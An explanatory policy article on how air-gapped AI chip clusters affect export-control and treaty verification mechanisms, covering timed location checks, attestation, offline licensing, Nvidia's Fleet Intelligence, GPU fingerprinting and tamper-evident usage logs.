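# Air-gapped AI clusters and chip controls that depend on network contact

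## What an air gap cuts off and what chip controls need from outside

An air-gapped AI cluster is a group of AI chips connected to one another but not to any outside network. Such clusters pose a problem for some AI governance proposals, in which a chip would keep exchanging messages with an outside party after its sale to establish where it is, what it is running, or whether it may keep running. An air gap blocks these messages but leaves the chips working. Anyone who designs or evaluates such a control therefore has to know what it needs from outside, how late that can arrive, and what the chip does in the meantime.

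### AI clusters and control after sale

AI chips are processors for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers connect thousands of them with fast links into a cluster that works on one computation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count a cluster as large-scale if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, and note that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands by early 2025. Nobody knows where all the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company, and hundreds of thousands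 to millions have no known owner.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but diversion (movement of the chips to a place or user that the rules forbid) can happen at any time after a sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, said exporters and officials had no reliable way to know who held the chips after export. In one case it recounts, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a case in which US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replica servers, with serial-number stickers,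 in place of machines that had already gone to China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors location checks, cites Financial Times reporting that more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology and can't inspect every data center that holds American chips, which makes building the check into the chip appealing. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. A June 2026 text from the bill's sponsor, Huizenga, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is more cautious and starts with a government assessment of which mechanisms could make verification reliable. Another reason for such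 checks would arise if states ever agree to limit AI development, because each will want evidence that the others comply. Baker and colleagues treat security features inside chips as one of six possible layers of such evidence.

AI work makes little use of outside networks once its inputs are in place. During training, the chips read examples from local storage, compute small corrections to the model's numerical parameters (its weights), share the corrections over the cluster's internal links, and repeat. Most of the data moves between chips, and the result is a file of weights. Running the model requires even less networking. The chips load the weights into memory and turn prompts into outputs, and the users can be in the same building. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

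An air-gapped site loses remote customers, tools that search the web, and easy software updates. Those losses would put a cloud company that rents out computing over the internet out of business, but a government laboratory or a military program may hardly notice them.

### Degrees of air gap

Under the strict definition in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), two systems separated by an air gap have no physical connection, and data passes between them only manually, under human control, as when a person carries a disk across a room. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* rules out wireless links as well as cables. People also use the term for networks that exchange data through a tightly controlled gateway, and this looser sense suits chip controls better. A verifier, the outside party that checks a chip's evidence, cares about which messages can cross the gap, in which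 direction, and how soon.

The strictest form of isolation is full separation, where nothing crosses once the operator has loaded the data and software. Few sites can operate this way for long, since models and security patches become outdated. Most isolated sites let staff bring in a drive, scan it and plug it in, and perhaps carry another out. A small signed file can be delivered this way as well as over a fiber line, but it arrives days later.

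Some sites use a one-way gateway. NIST's *Data Diode*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines this as a device that allows data to travel in only one direction. Such a gateway cannot carry both a request and its reply, and its direction matters for chip controls. An inward gateway lets updates and permissions enter but no secrets leave, while an outward one lets logs leave but gives attackers no way in.

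The mildest case is an intermittent link, such as a satellite connection that works for part of the day or a line that the operator opens for an hour each week. The cluster can answer a live check while the link is up, so a control that needs only occasional contact may be unaffected.

### Four causes of lost contact

Trend Micro's *A Look at the Threats to Air-Gapped Systems* sorts offline systems into those that operators disconnect for security and those that stay offline because of cost or poor connectivity. Chip controls must also account for accidental outages and for deliberate disconnection by the host, meaning the operator or state that physically holds the chips and controls their network links.

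All four causes of lost contact look the same to a verifier at first, because it receives no signal in any of them, but their histories differ. An operator who isolates a cluster under a security policy can declare this before installation, and the isolation is permanent. Poor connectivity is chronic, and a record of past contact would show it. An outage comes without warning and usually ends within hours or days; if a cable has broken, other customers on the same line lose service too. A host that disconnects on purpose can imitate any of the other three.

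How hard a host will try to defeat chip controls depends on its aims. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adopts a scale of three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still want to avoid getting caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they are indifferent to discovery. A covert adversary has a strong reason to disguise a disconnection as a plausible cable fault. An open adversary can disconnect the cluster without hiding it, and the verifier may be unable to do anything about it despite knowing the cause.

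Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This is reasonable when a host had promised to stay in contact and has no other explanation for its silence. But a verifier that treated all silence this way would presume a violation at every site with a bad satellite link and for every chip not yet in use. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip in shipping or in a warehouse cannot answer a location check, because the check works only after someone has installed and connected the chip.

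### Four kinds of dependence on contact

Chip controls fall into four groups according to what must cross the air gap for them to work, and this determines how much the gap impairs them.

(a) Delay-based location verification needs a live, timed exchange. A trusted server at a known place (a landmark server) sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near. A reply carried by courier can't show this, even if its signature is genuine, because its delay doesn't measure the chip's distance. O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with air-gapped data centers among the open research questions for this method.

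(b) Some controls need the chip to send out evidence, which can arrive late. The usual example is attestation, in which the chip uses a key held inside it to sign a report of which chip it is and what firmware or settings it runs. A chip could also sign a record of a large training run and keep it in memory until somebody collects it. A report from March remains good evidence about March, but it doesn't show what the host has done since.

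(c) Some controls need permission sent in, which can also be late. The chip needs a license, a signed message that allows that particular chip to run for a stated time or amount of use. (This is different from an export license, which a government grants for a sale.) *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which discusses air-gapped military and government sites, proposes licenses that the chip verifies locally and the operator renews when a connection or a physical delivery is available. With such offline licensing, a late delivery does no harm as long as the chip has some allowance, meaning use left under the licenses it already holds.

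(d) Some controls need no outside contact. A designer can build a fixed limit into the chip at manufacture, such as a cap on how many other chips it can exchange data with at high speed. The cap works the same way in an air-gapped cluster as in a connected one. However, a limit that made sense in the year of manufacture may be too loose or too strict three years later. CNAS prefers limits that the exporter can update, but each update then has to reach the chip from outside.

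Real designs don't always fit just one of the four. Attestation often needs a message in before the message out, because the verifier first sends a fresh random number so that the host cannot pass off an old report as new. Licensing can require the reverse. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security blocks, spread through the chip, that need authorization before the chip will run. Each authorization has to match random numbers that the chip has generated, so about 10 kB of data must leave the site first, and the paper concedes that this may worry operators of air-gapped data centers. Although 10 kB is tiny next to a model's weights, sending it would still break a rule that nothing leaves the site.

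Online licensing falls between a live exchange and late permission. The chip, or the server that houses it, contacts a license service at each start or at set intervals, as some office software does. A delay of a few seconds is harmless, but the connection must be working whenever a check is due.

Koopmanschap and Barten group kill switches with limits on speed and bandwidth as hardware-level controls, apart from authorization schemes such as offline licensing. This grouping makes sense for their purpose, which is to sort policies by what they restrict, but its members differ in whether they depend on outside contact. A fixed limit needs none, while a kill switch that waits for a remote command works only if the command reaches the chip. A host that expects the command can cut the cable first. Under a licensing scheme, a host that does this also stops receiving new licenses.

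### Fail open and fail closed

That difference lies in what happens when a message is missing. Electric locks on office doors differ in the same way during a power cut. Some need current to stay locked, so they fail open, letting people out but also letting thieves in. Others need current to release, so they fail closed, and the door stays shut to thieves and staff alike. Failing open may suit a stairwell, where people need a way out, while failing closed may suit a vault.

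A chip control fails open if the chip keeps working when the check cannot be completed, and fails closed if the chip stops or loses important functions. The term "fail safe" is best avoided here because an engineer and a regulator could both ask for a "fail-safe" chip and want opposite behavior. NIST's *fail safe* entry describes ending system functions in a way that prevents damage to life and property but might still cause a security compromise, and Slade (2006), in *Dictionary of Information Security*, notes that security people sometimes take the term to mean a tendency to fail open.

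Failing open and failing closed describe what happens after a missed check, and designers choose that response separately from the check itself. The same location check, with the same servers and signed replies, could lead to very different responses. A chip that misses it might run on as before while the verifier sends an inspector. It might lose its fast links to other chips after a grace period (the time between a missed check and its consequence) of 30 days. Or it might stop within the hour. *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes a middle course for its compliance check-ins. A chip that misses its window is restricted in what it can do but not shut down immediately, which is still a mild form of failing closed.

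A designer can make a chip respond to a missed check only if something inside the chip can detect the miss, such as a protected clock or a counter of work done. In an ordinary location check, the landmark server takes the measurement and the chip never receives the result. To make this check fail closed, the designer has to add a license, a signed permission that the verifier sends after each good result. The chip slows or stops when the last permission runs out. O'Gara and colleagues mention an alternative that needs no such license, in which the chip works out its own location and restricts itself. The problem does not arise with fixed limits, which involve no checks.

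The table sets the main kinds of control against the four kinds of dependence.

| Control | (a) Live timed exchange | (b) Evidence sent out | (c) Permission sent in | (d) With no contact at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by timing | Required | The timed reply itself | Only if the check is to fail closed | Gives no result |
| Attestation | Not required | Required; can be late | Only if the check is to fail closed | Chip can store reports, but no verifier sees them |
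| Online license | Live connection, but timing does not matter | Usually a request that identifies the chip | Required at the moment of the check | No new permission arrives |
| Offline license | Not required | Only in designs that use random numbers from the chip | Required; can be late | Works until the allowance runs out |
| Fixed on-chip limit | Not required | Not required | Not required | Works as before |

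## Checking where isolated chips are

Of the controls described so far, only the timed location check needs a live exchange, so an air gap affects it most. Brass and Aarne argued for this check in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They compared it with satellite positioning and with methods that locate a device using nearby networks, such as cell towers. They preferred timing because the alternatives are easy to fool and because existing chips could probably support timing checks through a firmware update.

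### From a timed reply to a distance

The check has five steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge containing a fresh random number, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives, and checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip produced it.
4. The server halves the round-trip time and converts it into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
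5. The verifier compares that distance with the chip's registered site and with the nearest territory where the chip is forbidden.

If the challenges were predictable, the host could have the chip sign replies in advance and store them on an ordinary computer near the server.

Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, which is roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If T is the one-way delay in milliseconds and D is the distance to the chip in kilometers, then:

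D ≤ 200 × T

A one-way delay of 5 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Radio and laser links can carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, so a verifier can allow for them by assuming 300 km per ms instead of 200, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. No host can get around the 1,500 km limit. Other sources of delay, such as a congested router or the chip's own signing, only lengthen the measured delay, so a slow reply could come from a nearby chip or a distant one.

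IAPS works through an example with real network measurements and a landmark server in Osaka. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the one-way delay to Osaka is 4.665 ms. This means the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. In a second version, the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, and the delay is 24.24 ms. The bound is now 4,848 km, which covers all of Japan and much of China. The verifier can't tell whether the chip is in China, but it has a reason to investigate.

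The choice between 200 and 300 km per millisecond can decide whether a chip is cleared. At 300, the speed of light in a vacuum, the check shows only that a chip that really is in Tokyo is within about 1,400 km of the Osaka server. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so the chip would not be cleared. After experiments with real delays, IAPS thought that the 300 figure might wrongly leave more than half of chips uncleared. More servers would help, since one in Tokyo would give a much shorter delay.

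Verifying a chip's location is harder near a border. Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave, is about 100 km from Gdansk, Poland, so a server in Gdansk would need to measure a one-way delay under 0.5 ms to show that a chip was not in Kaliningrad.

### Why nobody can carry the reply

The Earth's circumference is about 40,000 km, so no two places on its surface are more than about 20,000 km apart. A signal in fiber can cover that distance in about 100 ms (67 ms at the vacuum speed of light), so a longer one-way delay doesn't rule out any place on Earth. If a courier took the challenge in and brought the reply out within a day, the fiber bound would place the chip only within 8.6 billion km, which wouldn't narrow down its location on Earth.

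Some sites with a working connection have the same problem. A geostationary satellite orbits almost 36,000 km above the equator, so a message takes about 240 ms to travel up to it and back down. A remote site that depends on such a link can never pass a timed check, even with an honest operator and good equipment. Links through low-orbit satellites are much faster, but because the signal travels partly through space, the verifier has to use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives a looser limit on distance.

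An intermittent cable link causes less trouble. One exchange takes a fraction of a second, so a cluster of several thousand chips could respond during a one-hour connection each week. The results would show where the chips were only during that hour, and the host could move them during the rest of the week.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends one-way gateways for facilities that must protect AI models from the most capable states, but these gateways rule out a timed round trip. A designer might instead have the chip do the timing. The server would broadcast the time through an inward gateway, the chip would sign a record of when the broadcast arrived by its own clock, and a courier could bring the record out weeks later. However, an ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 10 parts per million is wrong by 100 ms in less than three hours, which makes the distance bound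 wide enough to cover the planet. IAPS warns that precise timekeeping on the chip brings its own security problems, and suggests relying on the server's clock instead, which requires a live reply.

### Accuracy, cost and blind spots

One server lets the verifier place the chip within a circle on the map. With several servers, the chip must be where the circles overlap. IAPS estimated that such methods are precise to between 10 km and 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and on how many servers are nearby. The best published results had a median error under 10 km, but they relied on excellent server coverage and mostly didn't account for an adversary. More recent estimates are less optimistic. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) gives a best case of about 20 miles (32 km), which it attributes to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging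 Technology (CSET). This is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters to expect a general, country-level location. That is often enough for export controls, and it is far more location information than BIS currently has.

The imprecision comes mainly from indirect internet routes. In one of IAPS's examples, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km, though the cities are 7,500 km apart. The average delay between Seoul and Shanghai was about the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul.

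The check costs little compared with the value of the chips. In 2024, IAPS expected that a few dozen servers at most would cover the world, and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald gave higher figures of under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

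CSET judged methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026), report co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks. CSET therefore favors timed checks supplemented by a few inspections. Timed checks can't reach isolated sites, which leaves only inspections, the more expensive method. If many sites are isolated, a budget that assumed few inspections will be too small.

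CSET also thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. The most important one here is that the check works only on chips that are installed and connected, so it misses any diversion in transit and any chip that a smuggler installs but never connects. Even a successful check doesn't show who is using the chip, and a customer in a forbidden country may be renting it remotely.

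Hosts can also interfere with the measurement. Adding delay makes the circle larger, which may hide a move across a nearby border, though the verifier can refuse to clear any chip that takes longer than a set time to respond. Unusually fast private links can distort estimates that assume ordinary internet delays. An adversary who takes over a landmark server can make it report any timing. IAPS concluded that a determined state could probably get around the check but that it would still deter or catch many less capable smugglers. That seems fair for export controls, where finding some of the smuggling is useful, but it is less reassuring for a treaty between states.

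### Substitutes for an isolated site

An operator that can't answer live challenges may still be able to offer other evidence of where its chips are. Four kinds are worth considering, and they differ in what they prove and for how long.

GPS receivers don't transmit, so satellite positioning seems compatible with an air gap. The site could store a signed position and hand it over months later. In good conditions, the position is accurate to within a few meters. However, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the signals are too weak to get through data-center walls. The site would need an outdoor antenna and a cable leading in, both under the host's control. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, and cheap equipment can imitate them. Researchers from the University of Texas at Austin once used false signals to steer an $80 million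 yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

IAPS considered two remedies for false satellite signals. Receivers that resist them usually need extra hardware, such as several antennas, that would not fit on an AI chip, and governments reserve the encrypted signals for military use. A satellite position therefore proves only that a certain signal reached the antenna at a certain moment. That may be enough for a verifier if the host has little to gain from cheating. A satellite position also reveals the site's location to within meters. A military operator may object to this more than to a timed check, which gives only a rough area.

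A trusted landmark device inside the site is more promising. The verifier installs a sealed box with its own key and clock. The box sends timed challenges to the chips over the cluster's internal network and keeps a signed log of the results. Only the log has to leave the site, and a courier can carry it out at any time because the response times are already recorded.

At such short range, the time a chip spends signing its reply matters more. Light covers 200 m of fiber in a microsecond, but a chip may need far longer than that to compute a signature, and every millisecond spent signing adds 100 km to the bound on its distance. The designer can subtract the shortest possible signing time, or have the chip do the slow cryptography beforehand so that the timed part of the reply is only a few simple bits.

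The log shows that the chips are close to the box, but not where the box is. An inspector knows where the box was on the day of installation, but the host could later move it and the chips together. Seals fixing the box to the building would make such a move visible at the next visit, and a motion sensor with its own battery could record it. The box must also withstand tampering. IAPS warns that landmark servers within an adversary's physical reach are especially exposed, and this box would be a landmark server kept in the host's own building for years. If the box resists tampering, its evidence is good up to the last entry in the most recent log.

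In a simpler version with no box, the servers in the cluster time signals between themselves and record whether they are still together. This could reveal the removal of a few racks, but not a host moving the whole cluster.

An inspector can also bring a portable device, connect it to the internal network, and run the timed check from inside the building. The device serves as the landmark, and the inspector knows where it is. This check is also much stronger than reading labels. The replica servers in the Super Micro case carried the right serial-number stickers, but a replica has no key and can't sign a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen the machines and a signed report from a powered-on chip to confirm the result. The timing adds protection against a hidden line to chips elsewhere, because a round trip through fiber to a chip 300 km away adds at least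 3 ms.

A visit confirms where the chips are only for that day. Operators of many isolated sites will dislike connecting a foreign device to a protected network, and may insist on examining it beforehand and keeping it afterwards. Still, some supporters of the Chip Security Act have visits in mind for such sites. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, cites periodic on-site audits as the option in the bill that protects air-gapped data centers.

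The last substitute is to check the chips' location once, at installation, and then isolate them. Before loading anything sensitive, the operator connects the chips to the outside so they can respond to the landmark servers, then disconnects them permanently. This is cheap and requires little of the site. It would expose chips that went missing between the factory and the data center, because they would never report from the declared location.

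But the evidence soon becomes outdated after that day, because a host can empty a rack in hours and fly the contents elsewhere. The smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian case installed the chips before shipping them on, so they would probably all have passed a check at installation.

| Substitute | What crosses the air gap | What it proves | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Radio signals in; a stored position out, possibly late | That the antenna received signals matching the site | The moment of the reading |
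| Landmark device inside the site | A signed log out, possibly late | That the chips are close to the device | Until the last log entry, if nobody has moved or altered the device |
| Portable device | The inspector and the device | That genuine chips are in or near the building | The day of the visit |
| Check at installation | One live exchange | That the chips were within the distance bound | The day of the check |

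For a cluster that will stay isolated for years, the best combination is probably a check at installation, a sealed device that keeps a log, and occasional visits to confirm that the device hasn't moved. The visits cost the most, but without them the log can't show that the cluster is still where it was installed.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia, the largest chip designer, already has software that can estimate a chip's location. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring chips across data centers. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), the company would not say at the time whether the technology could prevent smuggling. In March 2026, Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Representative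 Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking.

The tool consists of a program on each server, called the agent, and a service that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia says the agent streams readings on power, temperature, use and errors to the service. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, it also collects signed evidence of each chip's identity and firmware, which a remote Nvidia service checks every day or on demand. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the widely used H100, the tool provides the monitoring but not this attestation.

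Those readings don't include a machine's location. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that the software can estimate it by timing messages between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers, much as in the method above. PC Guide describes the accuracy as similar to looking up where an internet address is registered. Operators can also give each machine a "compute zone", which the dashboard uses to group machines by site, but operators enter this label themselves, so it isn't evidence of where the machine is.

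Fleet Intelligence has an offline mode. Nvidia's *Usage* page, part of the tool's documentation, describes a command for places without network access that collects readings for a set period and writes them to a local folder as CSV or JSON files. The readings help an isolated operator look after its hardware, but they can't replace a location check, because no outside server takes part and so there is no delay to measure. Anyone with access to the folder could also edit the files, so a regulator would need a separate signature before relying on them. Enrolling a machine in the hosted service requires a connection to that service.

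On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require "neoclouds" (specialist cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The company presented the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and said it would continue its own checks at customer sites after shipment. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and that the changes matter most to partners with business in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

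The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide estimate. That is also far fewer than the 450,000 chips that smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate Tavenner cites. As Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a company that declines.

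Neoclouds are a sensible place to begin, because smugglers can use them as cover and because renting out chips over the internet already requires a connection. For the same reason, regulators can learn little about isolated clusters from the requirement. It doesn't apply to a government laboratory that runs its own chips, and a smuggler who buys through a reseller has no reason to enroll. If an enrolled company disconnects, Nvidia's service would stop receiving data, but the chips would keep working at full speed because the agent is read-only and can't slow them down.

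## Checking the identity, software and past use of isolated chips

A verifier usually wants to know more than a chip's location, and may also ask which chip has answered, what firmware it runs, and how much work it has done since the last check. The answers don't depend on timing, so they are still useful when carried out of an isolated site on a drive. But they need other things from outside the site, as Nvidia's attestation system shows.

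### How Nvidia's chips attest

Nvidia built its system for confidential computing, in which a customer rents a chip in someone else's data center and wants to check it before sending secrets. A regulator would be in much the same position, since it doesn't control the machine or trust the party that does.

The verifier first sends the chip a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the chip includes in its signed report. Nvidia fuses the private signing key into the silicon at manufacture, and says software, firmware and the host never have access to it. The body of the report consists of measurements of the chip's state. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to its reference-value service, these cover the hardware settings, the firmware, the driver's microcode, and the chip's condition at startup and while running.

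To establish whose key signed the report, the verifier follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key to an Nvidia root certificate that it already trusts. This shows that the chip is genuine, but a genuine chip can run altered firmware. The verifier therefore also compares the measurements with reference values, the results that Nvidia expects from its official releases. Nvidia publishes these values in separate signed files for the driver and the firmware.

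Finally, the verifier checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, as it might after someone extracted a key. Nvidia's revocation service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results of a verification, includes this check for the chip's own certificate chain and the chain behind each of the two reference files.

A customer can leave all of this to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, the service receives the evidence, fetches the reference values and returns a signed result. Customers can instead use a local verifier, a program that makes the comparisons on their own machine. This program still contacts Nvidia's servers for reference values and revocation status, according to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. Intel, whose own attestation service can use the local verifier, also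 describes this dependence on Nvidia's servers.

### The same checks behind an air gap

| Step | Who can do it inside the site | What must come in | How long that stays good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random challenge | Any computer | Nothing for the operator's own check; an outside verifier sends its own number | One use |
| Signed report | The chip | Nothing more | Not applicable |
| Certificate chain | Local software | Nvidia's root certificate, once | Until it expires |
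| Reference values | Local software | A signed file for each driver and firmware version | Until the next update, unless Nvidia withdraws the file |
| Revocation | Local software, using a stored answer | A signed answer from Nvidia | One day in Nvidia's published example |

Reference values are easy to bring into an isolated site. The software can read them from a local folder, according to Nvidia's *Configuration Guide*. An operator can download the files on a connected machine and carry them across. Each file remains correct for its firmware version, so a site that hasn't updated its chips' firmware needs a new file only if Nvidia has revoked the certificate behind the old one.

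Checking for revocation is harder. The same guide offers no local folder for revocation data, only the address of an online service. The sample answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation* was valid for 24 hours from 05:56 on September 11, 2024. A verifier may also require the answer to contain a fresh random number, which rules out stored answers. Under Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, verification fails if revocation data is missing or expired. If an isolated site followed this strictly, its healthy chips would fail verification a day after the courier's last visit.

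The site could accept older answers instead. If it accepted answers up to 30 days old, a chip whose certificate Nvidia revoked the day after a delivery would keep passing for another 29 days. That may be acceptable to an operator who controls the building and mainly wants to catch faulty or substituted hardware. Nvidia also sells Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and revocation data on the premises. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for air-gapped systems, but customers need an agreement with the company, and somebody still has to keep the stored copies current.

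Fetching the answers also reduces privacy, because each revocation request identifies a certificate. An operator that asks about every chip therefore gives Nvidia an inventory of the cluster. A military site may not want to do this, even from a separate machine.

All these arrangements help the operator check its own chips, but an outside verifier learns nothing until someone carries the reports out. The verifier can check them against current reference values and revocation answers, though the reports get older on the way.

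### A report carried out by courier

Nvidia's software already supports most of this. Nvidia's *Command Reference* describes one command that saves a chip's evidence to a file and another that verifies the file later, provided that the user supplies the original nonce. Suppose a verifier uses these commands with a courier:

- **Day 0:** The verifier generates a nonce, keeps a copy, and gives it to the courier.
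- **Day 2:** The operator enters the nonce, and the chip signs a report that contains it. The courier collects the file.
- **Day 5:** The verifier reads the file, checks the signature and certificates, compares the measurements with current reference values, and asks Nvidia about revocation.

If everything matches, a genuine chip was running approved firmware with the reported settings when it signed the report. It must have signed between day 0, when the nonce was created, and day 5, when the file arrived. Nvidia's list of claims doesn't include the time of signing, so the only evidence for "day 2" is what the operator or courier says.

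A one-way gateway can narrow this down. With an outward gateway, the operator can send a hash of the report as soon as the chip signs it. (A hash is a short number computed from data so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash.) The hash would prove that the report existed by day 2. With an inward gateway, the verifier can deliver the nonce on the morning of day 2, which would prove that the chip didn't sign the report earlier.

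The report doesn't cover days 3 to 5. An hour after the report was signed, the host could have installed other firmware or flown the chip elsewhere. It could also have started a forbidden training run. The report wouldn't have revealed such a run even on day 2, because it covers the chip's firmware and settings, not its workload.

The slow exchange also gives the host two days' warning, which is enough time to restore approved firmware before the check, while a live check at a random moment gives almost no warning. Some chips have protection against reinstalling old firmware with known flaws, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the H100's version as probably not secure enough. More frequent couriers would help, but sending many challenges at once would not, because a host with 30 nonces could have the chip sign all 30 reports as soon as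 they arrive.

### Fingerprints in place of stored keys

Attestation also assumes that the signing key exists only inside the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design confidential computing to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. These attackers might extract the key with laboratory tools such as focused ion beams, and could then sign convincing reports on an ordinary computer. An isolated site would give them the time and privacy to try.

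Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small manufacturing differences instead. Their test program makes the chip's processing units race to increment a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The verifier supplies a number, called the seed, that alters the race, so a result for one seed can't be reused for another. The verifier records each chip's results for many seeds before sale, and later requests the result for one of those seeds again.

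The experiment used 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips and two seeds, with ten runs per seed on each chip, or 480 runs in all. When Tee and Happel compared a single new run with the recorded ones, the closest match was the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two new runs raised this to 100%.

That is encouraging, but 24 chips is a tiny sample when one cluster can contain tens of thousands, and a larger pool will contain more chips that resemble each other. Tee and Happel, who presented the work at a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, call it a proof of concept. They list as open questions whether a fingerprint survives transport, power cycles and temperature changes.

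Isolation weakens the method further, because the method is secure only if the host can't compute the right answer without the chip in the time allowed. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, but an exchange by courier gives the host days, which it could spend simulating the chip. An inspector or a sealed device inside the site could restore the time limit by timing the runs.

Small timing differences matter even over a live connection. A host that made the program 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 km from a location check. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also combines a fingerprint with a distance bound, but its method is meant for hosts that cooperate.

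### Records of past use

Neither a key nor a fingerprint shows what a chip did between two checks. Finding that out requires something inside the site to keep a record.

A counter is the simplest record of a chip's past use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that H100s already count arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic over their links, and that designers could adapt these counters for governance. A verifier would need a counter that the host can't reset and that keeps its value when the power is off. The chip could then include the reading in each signed report.

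Suppose a courier collects readings from an H100's operation counter on day 2 and day 32. The chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, or at most about 2.6 × 10^21 in 30 days. If the counter has risen by 10^21, the chip averaged about 39% of its maximum. The verifier still doesn't know whether the chip was training a model or answering questions. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya expects such totals to be too coarse to catch covert AI development.

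A chained log holds more detail. Each entry might record the firmware version, the running time and the number of connected chips, along with the hash of the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its hash, which no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Deleting the latest entries would leave the chain intact, so the chip should also number the entries and sign the latest number and hash. The verifier could then learn from the day 32 report which firmware the chip ran on days 3 to 5. That would be too late to stop anything, but the verifier could still impose a penalty.

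Complete records of what went into and came out of a model would be too bulky and too secret to hand over. The host can commit to them instead, by keeping the records and giving the verifier only their hashes. It can even combine a month of hashes into a single one of 32 bytes. The verifier later picks records at random and checks that they match what the host committed to. If a fraction p of the records would reveal a violation and the verifier examines n of them, then:

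Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Cankaya calculates that 300 samples have a 95% chance of catching a violation that affects 1% of the records, and that 3,000 samples have the same chance if it affects 0.1%. The required sample sizes don't grow with the size of the cluster, but the calculation assumes that checking a bad record always exposes it. A commitment stops the host from changing a record later but not from writing a false one in the first place, so the verifier needs its own device to capture the data or a way to test the records against the chip's counters.

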